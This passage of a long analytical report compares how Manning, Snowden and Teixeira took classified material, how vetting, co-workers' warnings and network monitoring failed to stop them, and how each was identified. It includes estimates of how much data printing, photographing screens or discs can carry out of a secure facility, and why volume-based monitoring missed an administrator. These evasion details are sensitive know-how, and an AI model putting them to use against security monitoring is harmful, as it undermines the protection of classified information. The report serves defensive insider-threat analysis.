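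Gellman writes that Snowden gave archives of NSA documents to four journalists: Gellman himself, Laura Poitras, Glenn Greenwald and Ewen MacAskill. Neither his essay nor the public text of the committee's report shows how many of the documents Snowden took were in those archives. By 19 August 2016, according to the committee, news organisations had published or referred to less than a tenth of one percent of the documents he took, which means fewer than 1,500.

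For their damage assessment, the intelligence agencies divided the documents into three tiers:

- Tier One: documents that the media had disclosed, in whole or in part.
- Tier Two: documents that Snowden would have collected along with Tier One, judging by the forensic evidence, and that the agencies linked to the media's holdings, although nobody had published them.
- Tier Three: a category whose description the reviewers blacked out, presumably the remainder.

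By May 2016 the agencies were still working through Tier One and had not assessed the other two. The Defense Department instead reviewed all 1.5 million documents, "out of an abundance of caution", to find the greatest damage that could have resulted. Assuming the worst makes sense for a department deciding which plans to change, but it isn't evidence that every document left the building, and it is even weaker evidence that a foreign government has them all.

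### How far to trust the committee's account

The House Intelligence Committee called its work a review rather than an investigation. To avoid interfering with a future trial, it interviewed nobody the Justice Department had identified as a possible witness, so it did not hear from Snowden or the people who had worked beside him. Marcy Wheeler objected to this deference to the criminal case in her blog Emptywheel's *Working Thread*, a page-by-page critique of the full report.

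The limitation matters less for the committee's account of the downloading, which relied mostly on an NSA paper of October 2014 about Snowden's methods. The NSA had its own network records and forensic specialists, and it needed an accurate answer so that it could close the gaps. The limitation matters more for the account of his character, which relied on remarks such as a co-worker's description of him as arrogant, passed on by an NSA lawyer. The critics have concentrated on the passages about his character and past, and have said less about Wget or the network drives.

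Several of their corrections are convincing. The committee said Snowden never obtained the equivalent of a high school diploma. Gellman wrote for The Century Foundation that he had seen the official Maryland test report, which listed a diploma number and a score of 3,550, well above the 2,250 needed to pass. The committee also said Snowden left Army training because of shin splints, not broken legs as he claimed. Gellman said Army records showed a diagnosis of stress fractures in both shins. In a footnote to its full report, the committee acknowledged that an associate of Snowden's claimed to have seen the school records, but it replied that Snowden himself had written online in 2006 that he had no diploma, and it left its summary unchanged.

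The summary of the committee's report also says that Snowden "doctored his performance evaluations" at the CIA, but the body says that he modified the review software by manipulating the font. According to Gellman, Snowden had found a security hole in the web page and demonstrated it with his supervisor's permission, changing how the evaluation looked but not its content. The committee and Gellman disagree about whether he had permission, but the committee's own details don't support the impression that he rewrote his evaluation.

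The evidence on both sides is thinner about whether Snowden cheated on a test he took in September 2012 for a job in the NSA's hacking unit. The committee says he passed after finding the questions and answers among the documents he had taken. Gellman doubted that an engineer with years of experience would need to steal the answers to an exam for new military recruits, but said he couldn't be sure.

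Gellman told his readers that he had received documents from Snowden and was writing a book about the case, so he had a stake in it. He also wrote the essay when only the report's summary was public. The committee had a political purpose too. The Federation of American Scientists noted that on 15 September 2016, the date of the report, the committee's members wrote to President Obama urging him not to pardon Snowden. A film sympathetic to Snowden opened the next day. All 22 members, from both parties, signed the report, so it was not partisan in the usual sense. But the committee oversaw the programmes that Snowden exposed, so his leak reflected on its own work.

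Snowden dismissed the summary as "so artlessly distorted that it would be amusing" if it were not an act of bad faith, according to Weber's *House committee counters Edward Snowden pardon push, biopic with brutal report*. When the full version came out in December, he called it accidentally exonerating, Common Dreams (2016) reported. He also rejected the claim that he had been in contact with Russian intelligence services since reaching Moscow. The reviewers blacked out most of the section on these alleged contacts. The main evidence left is a Russian member of parliament's remark that Snowden "did share intelligence", with no explanation in the public text of how the politician would have known.

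Snowden said he had raised his concerns with more than ten officials before the leak. The committee found no record of this, only an e-mail of April 2013 in which he asked the NSA's lawyers whether executive orders rank equally with statutes. It argued that he could have come to Congress in confidence, but conceded that the 1998 whistleblower law didn't explicitly forbid reprisals, and relied on a Defense Department regulation for that protection. Emptywheel's *Why Is HPSCI’s Snowden Report So Inexcusably Shitty?* quotes Patrick Eddington, a policy analyst, who said that the committee had blocked an attempt in 2012 to extend whistleblower protection to intelligence contractors. This dispute is about whether the leak was justified, and has little bearing on how he carried it out.

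The memoir and the committee largely agree on the basic facts. Both accept that Snowden was a contractor with authorised access, that his work in Hawaii centred on managing and moving documents, and that he took a large collection of classified documents and gave archives of them to journalists. They also agree that he lied to his employer, Booz Allen, about why he needed time off. He said he needed treatment for epilepsy, then flew to Hong Kong. A security officer could draw most of the practical lessons from these points alone. The number of documents, the borrowed credentials and the Russian contacts remain in dispute.

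### The charges and his present position

Federal prosecutors filed a sealed complaint against Snowden in Virginia on 14 June 2013, and the government made it public a week later. It charges him with theft of government property, unauthorised communication of national defence information, and wilful communication of classified communications intelligence to an unauthorised person (The Register, 2013). Each charge carries up to ten years in prison. An FBI agent's supporting affidavit stayed under seal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prosecutors file Espionage Act charges against Edward Snowden*. Prosecutors did not include the computer-fraud charge that was heavily disputed in Manning's trial, so the complaint doesn't depend on whether Snowden exceeded his authorised access.

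Snowden flew from Hong Kong to Moscow on 23 June 2013. The committee says he fled to Russia. Gellman says he was trying to reach Ecuador and that the United States trapped him in the airport's transit area by revoking his passport. Russia granted him asylum on 1 August.

The government has since won a civil case against him. It sued in September 2019, on the day his memoir came out, because he had not submitted the book to the CIA and the NSA for review, as his contracts required. A year later he agreed to forfeit more than $5 million in earnings from the book and from speeches, while keeping the right to appeal, according to CNN's *Edward Snowden Fast Facts*. He received permanent residency in Russia in October 2020 and citizenship in September 2022, and he still lives in Moscow. In October 2026 his lawyer, Anatoly Kucherena, said that Snowden's wife and children were also applying for Russian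 citizenship, according to Lenta.ru's *Адвокат рассказал о получении российского гражданства женой и детьми Сноудена* (2026).

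## Teixeira: notes, printouts and photographs from a secure facility

Jack Teixeira, like Edward Snowden, maintained computers that other people used to read intelligence, but his leak took much less skill. He searched JWICS for reports, read them on screen and took their contents out of the SCIF, at first apparently in notes and later on printed pages. Nothing in the public record suggests that he used bulk-download software or anyone else's password.

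FBI agents and prosecutors wrote the early court papers to justify arresting Teixeira and keeping him in custody, so the papers give the prosecution's side. But he later pleaded guilty to all six counts of the indictment, so the main facts are not in dispute. The Department of the Air Force Inspector General examined how his unit behaved and left Teixeira's motives and actions to the criminal investigation.

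### Why a maintenance worker could read intelligence

Teixeira enlisted in September 2019, the year he left high school, and served with the 102d Intelligence Wing. He mainly maintained and troubleshot the classified workstations that other members of the wing used, according to the Justice Department's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. A technician doing this work needs to log in to JWICS, at least to check that a repaired machine connects. But Teixeira's login also gave him access to the intelligence on the network, which he could search with a system that covered the whole intelligence community.

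The Inspector General thought computer specialists needed access to the system but not to the intelligence on it. A technician can check that a page loads without reading it, or could use a test page that contains no intelligence. Restricting Snowden this way would have been harder, because he moved files between servers and needed an account that could open them. Repairing a workstation seldom requires such an account, so narrower accounts would probably not have hindered the wing's technicians much.

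In July 2021 Teixeira signed two agreements on the use of the wing's computers. Prosecutors attached both to the Justice Department's *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023). In one, he promised not to open any file "not required to perform my job". The other warned that responsibility for classified information "ultimately rests with each person who uses or has access to the system". He could still open files he didn't need for his job, and his promise was the main thing meant to stop him.

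His colleagues could have enforced the need-to-know rule, but some thought a clearance and a JWICS account were sufficient permission. The Inspector General attributed this confusion partly to official guidance, most of which makes the person sharing information responsible for deciding who needs to know it. Only a few standards, including the rules for compartmented information, also forbid people to acquire more information than their duties require.

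The unit added to the confusion by inviting its computer specialists to weekly intelligence briefings. The effort, called "know your why", was meant to show them what the wing did and why the classified networks had to keep running. The Inspector General called it improper because the briefings contained more highly classified information than the specialists needed to understand the mission, and because they made it unclear when to question someone's need to know. A sergeant who saw a technician reading a report on a foreign army would have no obvious reason to object if the unit had briefed the technician on similar matters a few days earlier.

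### From written summaries to photographs

Investigators dated the start of the leak earlier as they learned more. In April 2023 a member of Teixeira's chat group told the FBI that the posts began around December 2022, according to the *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Criminal Complaint* (Lueckenhoff, 2023). The Inspector General's report four months later put the start in February 2022, and the Justice Department's later announcements put it "in or around January 2022". Teixeira's own messages support the February date. The day after the first public reports of the leak, he asked an acquaintance to find and delete his posts from February 2022.

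An intelligence agency's audit of his searches also goes back to 26 February 2022, two days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to the Justice Department's detention motion, he ran hundreds of searches, many of them about that war, and opened hundreds of classified documents. Some searches were unrelated to the war, such as those on or around 30 July 2022 for several mass shootings in the United States and for Ruby Ridge, the site of a deadly siege by federal agents in 1992.

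Teixeira posted on Discord, where users gather in chat rooms called servers. He ran a server for discussing world affairs and wars. He also encouraged other users to ask for information they wanted to see, so his audience influenced what he looked for.

At first Teixeira posted text on Discord. JWICS has no connection to Discord, so he had to carry the words out and retype them. Written notes were one likely way he did this. In September 2022 a colleague saw him writing on a sticky note while he viewed intelligence. He put a note in his pocket, according to an Air Force memo quoted by Good Morning America, but nobody established what was written on it.

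According to his messages, he usually divided the material by agency, left out whatever he thought unimportant and copied the rest in as much detail as he could. In December 2022 he told another user that he had written such reports almost daily. But he would not reproduce a long document in full: "Not gonna type out 35 pages of information it's just not happening". Having to type limited how much he leaked, but he could still pass on the most important parts.

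The chat-group member also told the FBI that around January 2023 Teixeira began photographing documents at home instead of transcribing them at work. BBC News' *Jack Teixeira's charges in full* reported that several of the pictures show a kitchen countertop and floor tiles, which supports this account.

Photographing documents saved Teixeira the typing and preserved everything on the page, including any maps and tables. The visible classification markings also made the documents look genuine. But a photograph of a whole document is easier to trace than a paraphrase. In one case, Lueckenhoff wrote, an agency's logs showed that in February 2023 Teixeira had opened a Top Secret document on the war in Ukraine about a day before the chat-group member reposted its contents elsewhere.

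Some of the leaked pages had apparently been used to brief senior Pentagon officials. Analysts had already condensed a large amount of reporting into a few pages, so Teixeira did not have to collect thousands of raw reports to learn something valuable.

On 19 March 2023 Teixeira announced that he would stop his regular updates on the war, but offered to send people short summaries about their own countries by private message. The first public reports of the leak appeared on about 6 April. That day he searched the classified network for the word "leak", and Lueckenhoff inferred that Teixeira wanted to know whom the intelligence agencies suspected.

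The public court papers do not agree on a single measure of the leak, and they count different things:

- The FBI's affidavit of April 2023 refers to dozens of images of documents on public internet sites.
- The detention motion, two weeks after the arrest, refers to hundreds of documents that Teixeira viewed and hundreds of keyword searches.
- The sentencing announcement of November 2024 refers to hundreds of pages that he kept and passed on, and to images of hundreds of documents.

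If both sentencing figures are right, many of the documents were probably only one or a few pages long, which would fit briefing material. Either way, the number of documents is far below Manning's 700,000.

### Printing on the night shift

Teixeira worked nights in a three-person crew. When the wing had no intelligence mission under way, they were the only people in the SCIF. The Inspector General found that their main duties were to make sure the heating and air conditioning worked and to answer the phones. Even with three people on the crew, one of them at times had to carry out inspections or other tasks elsewhere in the building, alone and unsupervised for hours.

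The SCIF was also approved for open storage. Top Secret papers normally have to go into a safe or a vault, but in an open-storage area the room itself counts as the secure container, so staff may leave papers on desks and shelves. A stack of printouts on a desk therefore looks normal.

The unit had no permission controls to monitor print jobs and no rules for what people printed. The Inspector General concluded that anyone on the night shift had "ample opportunity" to print large amounts from JWICS without detection. According to Good Morning America, a prosecutor said at the plea hearing that Teixeira had "accessed and printed hundreds of classified documents".

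Teixeira's printing would have been easier to recognise as theft than Snowden's copying, which looked like his ordinary work. Few maintenance tasks, if any, require a technician to print hundreds of intelligence reports. A weekly list of who had printed what, read by somebody who knew each person's job, might have exposed him within weeks of his switch to printed documents. Members of his unit noticed his unusual interest in intelligence as many as four times, but the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit* says investigators found no evidence that his supervisors knew about the leaks.

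According to the sentencing announcement, Teixeira repeatedly removed classified documents from the secure facility, so any checks at the exit failed to find them.

### What blocked ports and drives leave open

The wing's written rules on removable media were much stricter than the practice in Manning's SCIF in Iraq. The user agreement attached to the Justice Department's detention motion allowed staff to use only discs and drives that security staff had issued. Users had to check media in with the wing's Information Assurance Office when they brought it into the SCIF and check it out when they removed it. The agreement also banned playing music discs on government computers, a habit that had made writable discs unremarkable in Manning's unit.

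Electronic transfers had similar limits. Users could move files to a more highly classified network themselves, through a one-way transfer service. Other transfers had to go through the Information Assurance Office, and nobody could move a classified file down to an unclassified network. Under the agreement, users were to mark printouts, secure them before leaving the terminal and shred any waste. The agreement had no equivalent of the check-out desk for discs.

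A technical block on discs and drives would have left the same gap. Disabling a workstation's USB ports and disc writer stops a user from saving files to portable storage, but the user can still read text on the screen and print it on any printer connected to the network. The user can also photograph the screen or memorize the text. Neither requires a connection to the computer, so the computer's own logs will not record it.

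These routes carry very different amounts of data. The estimates below assume that a page has 500 words and takes 3,000 bytes as plain text, that a person writes 25 words a minute, and that an office printer prints 25 pages a minute.

| Route | Amount assumed | Pages of text | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Main points of a short report | Less than one | Time to read it |
| Handwritten note | One sheet of 250 words | Half | 10 minutes |
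| Printouts | 500 single-sided sheets | 500 | 20 minutes |
| Camera pointed at a screen | One page every five seconds for eight hours | 5,760 | 8 hours |
| Writable compact disc | 700 million bytes, with text compressed to a quarter of its size | About 930,000 | Days of automatic downloading |

A full disc therefore holds as much text as more than 1,800 packets of printer paper. Manning's diplomatic cables alone would have filled about 500,000 pages. Someone who carried out one packet of 500 sheets per shift would need 1,000 shifts, or nearly four years of five-day weeks. Each packet would weigh about 2.5 kilograms. Printing on both sides would cut the time to nearly two years.

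A camera inside the SCIF would be more dangerous. At 5,760 pages a shift, a person could photograph all the cables in

500,000 ÷ 5,760 ≈ 87 shifts,

or about four months of weekdays. That assumes eight hours of uninterrupted photography every night, which would be exhausting and easy to notice in a staffed room, though less so in an empty one. Storage would not be the obstacle. A picture of a page might take up three million bytes, a thousand times as much as its text, but a phone with 128 billion bytes of storage could still hold more than 40,000 of them. Teixeira did his photography at home, so the number of sheets he carried out set the limit.

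That limit would not have hindered him much. If he removed 500 pages over the ten weeks from early January to mid-March 2023, he needed to take only ten each working day. Ten sheets fit inside a folded newspaper or under a jacket.

Blocking ports and drives therefore helps prevent the theft of a whole database but does little to protect a single important document. Manning took a large collection of cables, most of which mattered little individually, but one page showing where an army's troops are on a given day can do serious harm. Tighter rules on media may not explain why Teixeira leaked less than Manning. He wanted material that would interest a chat group, so he had to read and choose it, and there is no sign that he ever tried to take everything.

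### Arrest, sentence and court-martial

Teixeira tried to destroy the evidence once the leak became public. He asked an acquaintance to ban him from a Discord server because the ban came with an option to delete his messages. That option covered only the previous seven days. After his arrest on 13 April 2023, agents found a smashed tablet, laptop and games console in a dumpster at his home. He had told a colleague that his phone flew out of his truck window and that a lorry ran over it.

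Prosecutors asked the court to keep Teixeira in custody until trial, arguing in part that even if agents recovered every document and file, the government could not erase what he had learned from more than a year of reading. He remained in custody.

A grand jury indicted him in June 2023 on six counts under the Espionage Act of wilfully keeping and passing on national defence information. In announcing the indictment, the Justice Department said investigators had found at least one of the documents in digital form in an account linked to him. That could have been a photograph, so it is not evidence that he copied files from JWICS electronically.

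Teixeira pleaded guilty to all six counts in March 2024. The agreement set a sentencing range of 11 years to 16 years and eight months, according to the Justice Department's *Air National Guardsman Pleads Guilty to Unlawfully Disclosing Classified National Defense Information*. Prosecutors agreed not to bring further Espionage Act charges. In return, he had to answer questions from the Defense and Justice Departments and give back any sensitive material he still had.

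On 12 November 2024 Judge Indira Talwani sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison and three years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for nearly 17 years in prison, according to GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024). He apologised in court and accepted full responsibility. Talwani said that he had posted hundreds of documents over a year despite extensive training, but she also called it "truly unfortunate" that others had not done more to stop him, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*.

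The Air Force then court-martialled him separately at Hanscom Air Force Base in March 2025. He pleaded guilty to obstructing justice, and prosecutors dropped a charge of disobeying orders, according to Good Morning America's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to obstructing justice at court-martial*. He admitted destroying a phone, a hard drive and an iPad with a hammer and telling a friend to delete messages. The Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Pentagon leaker pleads guilty to obstructing justice* (2025) reported that his lawyers blamed a toxic culture at the base, poor training and weak supervision. The Inspector General's findings support the complaints about training and supervision, but Teixeira's superiors had twice told him to stop taking notes or researching intelligence. The judge accepted a plea deal that gave him a dishonourable discharge and no further prison time.

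In the sentencing announcement, officials said that Teixeira leaked the documents to impress friends on the internet. At his court-martial, he called the leak an act of conscience about the war in Ukraine and said his punishment was worth it if he had saved one life, according to CBS News. His messages from the time fit the government's account better. They show him enjoying an audience and offering to take requests, and when he announced that he would stop posting updates, he described them as a chance to share something very few people get to see.

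In May 2025 Teixeira's lawyer applied for a full pardon. Teixeira told ABC News that he expected President Donald Trump to see him as a supporter, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira hopes for a Trump pardon*. By early December 2026 there had been no public report that Trump had granted the pardon.

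## Vetting, co-workers' warnings and computer monitoring

Manning, Snowden and Teixeira had all passed background investigations before they took anything. All three had co-workers who noticed something wrong, and the networks they used recorded at least part of what they did. In each case somebody had information that might have prevented the leak or cut it short, but it rarely reached anyone who could act on it in time.

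### What the background checks found

Investigators collect records on a clearance applicant and interview people who know them. An adjudicator then weighs the findings and grants or refuses the clearance. Federal guidelines use a "whole person" standard, so one bad incident does not necessarily disqualify an applicant. The decision is based on what investigators knew at the time, and in Snowden's time the government usually repeated the check only after several years.

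Snowden's first background investigation, in 2005, turned up one negative comment. According to the House Intelligence Committee, a woman who knew him did not recommend him for access to classified information. A counsellor he had seen recommended him without reservations, and he passed a polygraph (lie-detector) test. He received a Top Secret clearance and became a CIA employee in August 2006.

One of Snowden's supervisors there described him as energetic and experienced, but wrote that he often responded badly to advice from senior officers and did not recognise the chain of command. The supervisor recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour between October 2007 and April 2008. Snowden later disobeyed orders by travelling back to Washington for medical appointments, and his supervisors recommended that he not return to his overseas post.

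The NSA did not know about these concerns when it accepted him as a contractor in 2009, partly because of timing. Intelligence agencies share clearance records through a database called Scattered Castles. NSA security staff checked it on 31 March, found nothing against him and approved his access a week later. About three weeks after the check, a new entry appeared in his record, apparently from the CIA, but the reviewers blacked out what it was. According to a footnote, the database's alert function was later repaired, so the NSA probably should have received a warning and did not.

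The CIA did act on the entry. When Dell tried to move Snowden to a CIA contract in September 2010, the agency refused to give him access to its information. Dell put him on leave for three months, then found him a job that needed no clearance. Yet in early 2012 he took the administrator's job at the NSA in Hawaii. The committee concedes that the NSA might have hired him even if it had seen the entry. The concerns in the public text are mostly about his temperament and obedience, and a manager who needed skilled technicians might have overlooked them.

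The government had another chance to find out when Snowden's clearance came up for review in late 2010. U.S. Information Services, a company that carried out background checks for the government, finished the review in May 2011 and reported nothing negative. After the leak, the National Counterintelligence Executive, a senior government security office, called that review "incomplete". The investigators had not tried to confirm his CIA employment or speak to his supervisors there. They had relied on his own account of a past security violation and obtained character references only from his mother and girlfriend.

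A call to the CIA would probably have revealed that Snowden's supervisors had doubts about him. But he did not begin mass downloading for another 14 months, so even a thorough review would have shown only that he was a difficult employee. He also took another polygraph before he moved to Hawaii. The first attempt was inconclusive, and he passed the second.

In March 2018 Teixeira's high school suspended him after a classmate overheard him talking about Molotov cocktails and guns at the school and making racial threats, according to the Justice Department's detention motion. Teixeira said he had been talking about a video game, but other students disagreed. The local police refused him a firearms card that year because of the remarks. His public defender later said that the incident had been thoroughly investigated and that Teixeira had returned to school after a psychiatric evaluation, according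 to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members*.

The people who vetted Teixeira apparently knew about the incident. In 2020 he applied again for a gun permit, and emptywheel's *Jack Teixeira's February 2022 Logs* (2023) quotes from his letter. He wrote that he had discussed the incident with the clearance investigator, who had also received the police reports and school letters. He offered his clearance as evidence that the police could trust him with a gun, and he got the permit that year.

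The letter is his own account, but the Department of the Air Force Inspector General also found that the background check had turned up "some negative information". The adjudicator approved him anyway and told the wing only the result. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs these checks, did not routinely share the details with units. The Inspector General concluded that Teixeira could have been monitored more closely, and that his unit might have reacted faster to his later behaviour if it had known about the concerns.

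emptywheel argued that the school incident should have kept him out of the military altogether. But by his own account he was 16 at the time, and the remarks suggested a risk of violence, not a risk that he would leak documents. The stronger criticism is that the adjudicator accepted a known risk without telling the people who would be working with it. There are reasons not to give line managers a person's whole file, which may include medical or family matters, but the wing's security officer could have received a short warning.

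More recent signs appeared only after Teixeira had his clearance. In November 2022 he wrote online that he would kill a large number of people if he had his way. In February 2023 he asked another user which rifle would be easy to fire from the back of an SUV. The Boston Globe reported intense criticism of the Defense Department for not noticing his online activity for months. His background check could not have found these messages because it was completed in June 2021, and he posted many of his messages in chat rooms that outsiders could not easily see.

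Army investigators found no fault with Manning's recruitment or clearance. O'Brien cites a military official who told *The Washington Post* that investigators traced the trouble to her personal life after she enlisted. But basic training had already gone badly, taking her six months instead of the usual ten weeks, according to *The Washington Times* (2013).

### Why the Army sent Manning to Iraq

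Manning's commanders had more direct warnings than a background investigator could have found. At Fort Drum she threw chairs at colleagues and shouted at higher-ranking soldiers, and her direct supervisor advised against sending her to Iraq. In August 2009 her supervisors referred her for therapy. A mental health specialist also recommended that she stay behind, according to Federal News Network's *WikiLeaks suspect deployed despite mental health specialist's warnings* (2011), but her immediate commanders sent her anyway.

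Manning's commanders were short of intelligence analysts. Officials familiar with the Army's inquiry said that commanders hoped to deal with her discipline problems once she was in Iraq, but that each then assumed somebody else was doing it. AP's *Boss* reports that Master Sergeant Paul Adkins, the senior enlisted soldier in her section, testified at her sentencing that ideally she would not have deployed, but that the Army needed her skills.

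Prosecutors defended the decision to deploy Manning by arguing that the Army often deployed soldiers with emotional difficulties at the time, and that this showed progress in reducing the stigma of mental illness, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Sergeant Skewered on Pic of Manning in Women's Wear*. They had a point, because fewer soldiers will ask for help if those who ask lose their jobs. But the Army could have sent Manning to Iraq without giving her unsupervised access to a network as large as SIPRNet. Her commanders seem to have treated deployment and access as a single decision.

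The warnings also stayed within the chain of command. Manning's lawyers wrote in a witness list that her supervisor was expected to testify that he told Adkins in mid-2009 that her emotional problems made her unsuited to military service, and then raised the matter every month. Their summary also says he was later appointed a security representative for the SCIF in Iraq, but did not carry out the duties, which included starting adverse reports on people's clearances. The defence wanted to blame her superiors, but if the summary is accurate, the person most worried about Manning had the authority to alert the clearance system and never used it.

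### Teixeira's four incidents

Teixeira's colleagues had better evidence than Manning's, because they saw him reading and copying material he did not need. Their first known concern dates from July or August 2022, when somebody saw him viewing intelligence on Top Secret websites. His supervisor heard about it, but nobody recorded it in writing.

The sticky-note incident followed on 15 September. Colleagues confronted Teixeira and told him to shred the note, but according to the Department of the Air Force Inspector General, nobody checked whether he did. His supervisor and another member of the unit wrote a memorandum for the record, an informal note kept on file. They ordered him to stop taking notes on classified information and to stop researching subjects he had no need to know about, but they did not tell the proper security official.

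On 25 October he asked very detailed questions at an intelligence briefing and tried to answer others, using what seemed to be Top Secret information. When leaders asked about its classification, he said it was classified but also available from open sources. They did not believe it was public. His superiors told him a second time to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence, and someone wrote another memorandum, but again no one told the security official.

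On 30 January 2023 a colleague saw Teixeira viewing intelligence again. This time the supervisor wrote a memorandum, and more senior members of the squadron learned about most of the earlier incidents. The squadron then gave security officials what the Inspector General called a "substantially minimized version" of the concerns, without the memoranda. The officials saw no reason to investigate. Teixeira had started photographing documents at home around the beginning of January.

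The Inspector General found that three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain understood their duty to report him and deliberately did not. Some members who knew more about his activities feared that security officials might "overreact". They were probably right to expect serious consequences, since the Inspector General thought that officials would have responded to a report by restricting his access and alerting investigators. A colleague who believed Teixeira was merely nosy might have thought that too harsh, but could not have known that he had been posting intelligence for months.

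Other rules made it easier to handle the matter informally. Guidance on security incidents varied, and some people wrongly thought that telling a supervisor was enough. Teixeira was serving on federal orders, so his local commanders had to coordinate any formal discipline with a squadron at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland, which some witnesses said took extra time. Supervisors could avoid this coordination by writing a memorandum instead, so some airmen accumulated memoranda without a proper review by commanders or security staff.

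The Air Force already had an office meant to connect such signs, the Counter-Insider Threat Hub, which collects information from computer monitoring, security staff, human resources, medical staff and commanders. A report from an airman reaches the hub through the wing's information protection office and the major command, but the hub never received the memoranda.

A full report on 15 September 2022 could have brought in investigators almost seven months before Teixeira's arrest, and before he began photographing documents. It would still have come more than six months after his first posts.

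Inspectors also found wider problems in the wing. Of the 199 members they met, 80% thought the security training was ineffective. Members described trusting co-workers without checking their access or need to know, leaving classified computers unlocked and letting others follow them through secure doors. Emptywheel quotes one colleague who told the FBI after Teixeira's arrest that he thought he would be the first victim if Teixeira ever shot anybody at work. It is unclear whether the colleague had told anyone this before.

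### What Snowden's and Manning's colleagues noticed

A fellow administrator came closer to discovering Snowden's theft than anyone else in the public record when he asked Snowden why he was using so much space on his network drive. The colleague could judge whether the answer sounded plausible, but to check it he would have had to ask whoever had supposedly assigned the work.

Snowden's other colleagues mostly noticed his manner and opinions. According to the House Intelligence Committee, they described him as smart, arrogant and introverted, and he was often late for work. One remembered him defending Manning. A colleague from an earlier posting recalled him trying to get information about the Iraq war that his job did not require. That attempt was relevant to security, but the other observations would also fit many reliable technicians.

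Manning's colleagues saw more disturbing behaviour, but the worst of it came too late to prevent the leaks. The table lists the main warnings and what Manning had already taken out of the SCIF by the time of each.

| Warning | Date | What Manning had taken out by then |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against deploying her | Mid-2009 | Nothing |
| Overturned a table, knocking computers to the floor, while another soldier counselled her about lateness | December 2009 | Nothing |
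| Told a superior that a published helicopter video looked like one on a classified page | April 2010 | War reports, the video and detainee assessments; the cables left on 10 April |
| E-mailed Adkins about her gender identity and distress | 24 April 2010 | Nearly everything WikiLeaks later published |
| Found curled up on the floor with a knife beside her; punched a colleague hours later | Early May 2010 | The same, plus a disc of further cables |

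Manning's lawyers argued that she would never have leaked the files if the Army had withdrawn her clearance. Withdrawing it in December 2009 would have prevented the leaks, but by late April 2010 it would have made almost no difference.

Much of the sentencing hearing concerned the April e-mail, in which Manning told Adkins that her gender identity had long caused her problems and attached a photograph of herself dressed as a woman. At the time, the military banned both openly gay and transgender soldiers. Courthouse News wrote that she would almost certainly have lost her clearance and her career if the e-mail had circulated. Adkins kept it to himself until November, nearly half a year after her arrest. He testified that he did not want the picture passed around, and that she was still producing useful work on Shia militias.

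Manning's violence and visible distress were relevant to whether she should work in a SCIF. Her gender identity was no sign that she would leak documents, but the ban gave her a reason to hide her distress and Adkins a reason to hide the e-mail. Two days after the e-mail, Adkins wrote a memorandum about her blank stares and "bizarre behavior", but addressed it to the file rather than to a superior, according to The Washington Times. When he found her on the floor in May, he talked to her for nearly an hour, then sent her back to her workstation.

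The Army later took action against 15 people and demoted Adkins. The Air Force also disciplined 15 people over Teixeira, including the wing commander, who lost his post, according to WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case*.

### What the computers recorded

Keeping a log stops nobody unless a person or a program also monitors it and can recognize unusual activity.

The government had good logs of Teixeira's activity. According to Lueckenhoff, one agency could list documents he had opened, and another could see his searches across the intelligence community's system. These logs helped investigators build the case against him, but nobody fully audited his searches until 17 April 2023, four days after his arrest.

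Spotting Teixeira would not have required a sophisticated program, because he was a computer technician running hundreds of searches about a foreign war. But whoever looked at the searches had to know that he was a technician, since the same searches would be normal for an analyst. The agencies that held the logs did not employ him, and nothing in the court papers suggests that they compared his searches with his duties. His unit knew his duties but apparently did not see the logs. The unit also did not monitor printing.

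emptywheel took the earliest date in the audit, 26 February 2022, as the limit of the records, which would make it hard to reconstruct how the leak began. It might also simply be the date of his first search. But if the leak began in January, as prosecutors later said, the audit may have missed some earlier activity.

The NSA monitored Snowden's network more closely. The House Intelligence Committee says the agency recorded everything users did on ordinary desktops while they were connected to the network, and that Snowden knew this. The Hawaii site was replacing these desktops with thin clients, which are little more than a screen and keyboard connected to a virtual computer on a server. In August 2012, Snowden requested a full desktop that he was supposed to use only to run a virtual computer. The committee's wording suggests that a desktop disconnected from the network might have escaped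 the logging, but reviewers blacked out the explanation of what he did.

Snowden copied files to his own network drive on the monitored network, but this raised no alert. A monitoring program usually compares a person's activity with a baseline, which is what that person or others in the same job normally do. Snowden's job was to move files, so his baseline was already high.

An administrator's ordinary work could hide a theft as large as Snowden's. On the assumptions used earlier for the size of his collection, the text of 1.5 million documents comes to about 144 billion bytes. Spread evenly over the 44 weeks from July 2012 to his departure in May 2013, that is about 3.3 billion bytes a week. This would add only about 3% for an administrator whose ordinary work involved 100 billion bytes a week, but it would be more than 150 times the usual amount for an analyst who normally opened 20 million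 bytes of text a week. A program set to catch a 3% increase would flag every administrator who had a busy week.

Checking which files Snowden copied would have worked better than measuring how much he copied. His job moving documents between servers gave him no reason to search the personal drives of people deciding on his job application, and his later job did not explain his evening trips to his old desk. A monitoring program or a security officer would have needed a record of his assigned tasks to recognise either as suspicious. The committee said that automatic detection of malicious Wget use would have helped, but administrators also used Wget legitimately, so the detector would have needed the same record to tell the two apart.

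SIPRNet had the weakest monitoring. Investigators used the State Department's firewall logs and the CIA website's records of Manning's visits only after her arrest. A reader's comment on emptywheel's *A Narrative Chronology of Bradley Manning's Alleged Leaks* quotes a December 2010 trade-journal article, which reported that the Defense Department had installed security software on 60% of SIPRNet computers. The software could monitor unusual access to data, but the department had not licensed the component meant to prevent data loss. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the fact that nobody asked Manning about the day her workstation made more than 149,000 connections to one server.

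### How investigators identified each leaker

Neither vetting nor monitoring led to any of the identifications. A colleague's warning did not do so either.

| Person | Start | Identification | Time between | Decisive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | First disc taken out, 8 January 2010 | Lamo's report to law enforcement, 25 May 2010 | Four and a half months | Manning's messages to Lamo |
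| Snowden | First mass download, 12 July 2012 | Employer's report to NSA security, 5 June 2013 | Nearly 11 months | Absence from work, then his own public announcement |
| Teixeira | First posts, about February 2022 | Discord's billing records, 12 April 2023 | About 14 months | A chat-group member's account and the billing records |

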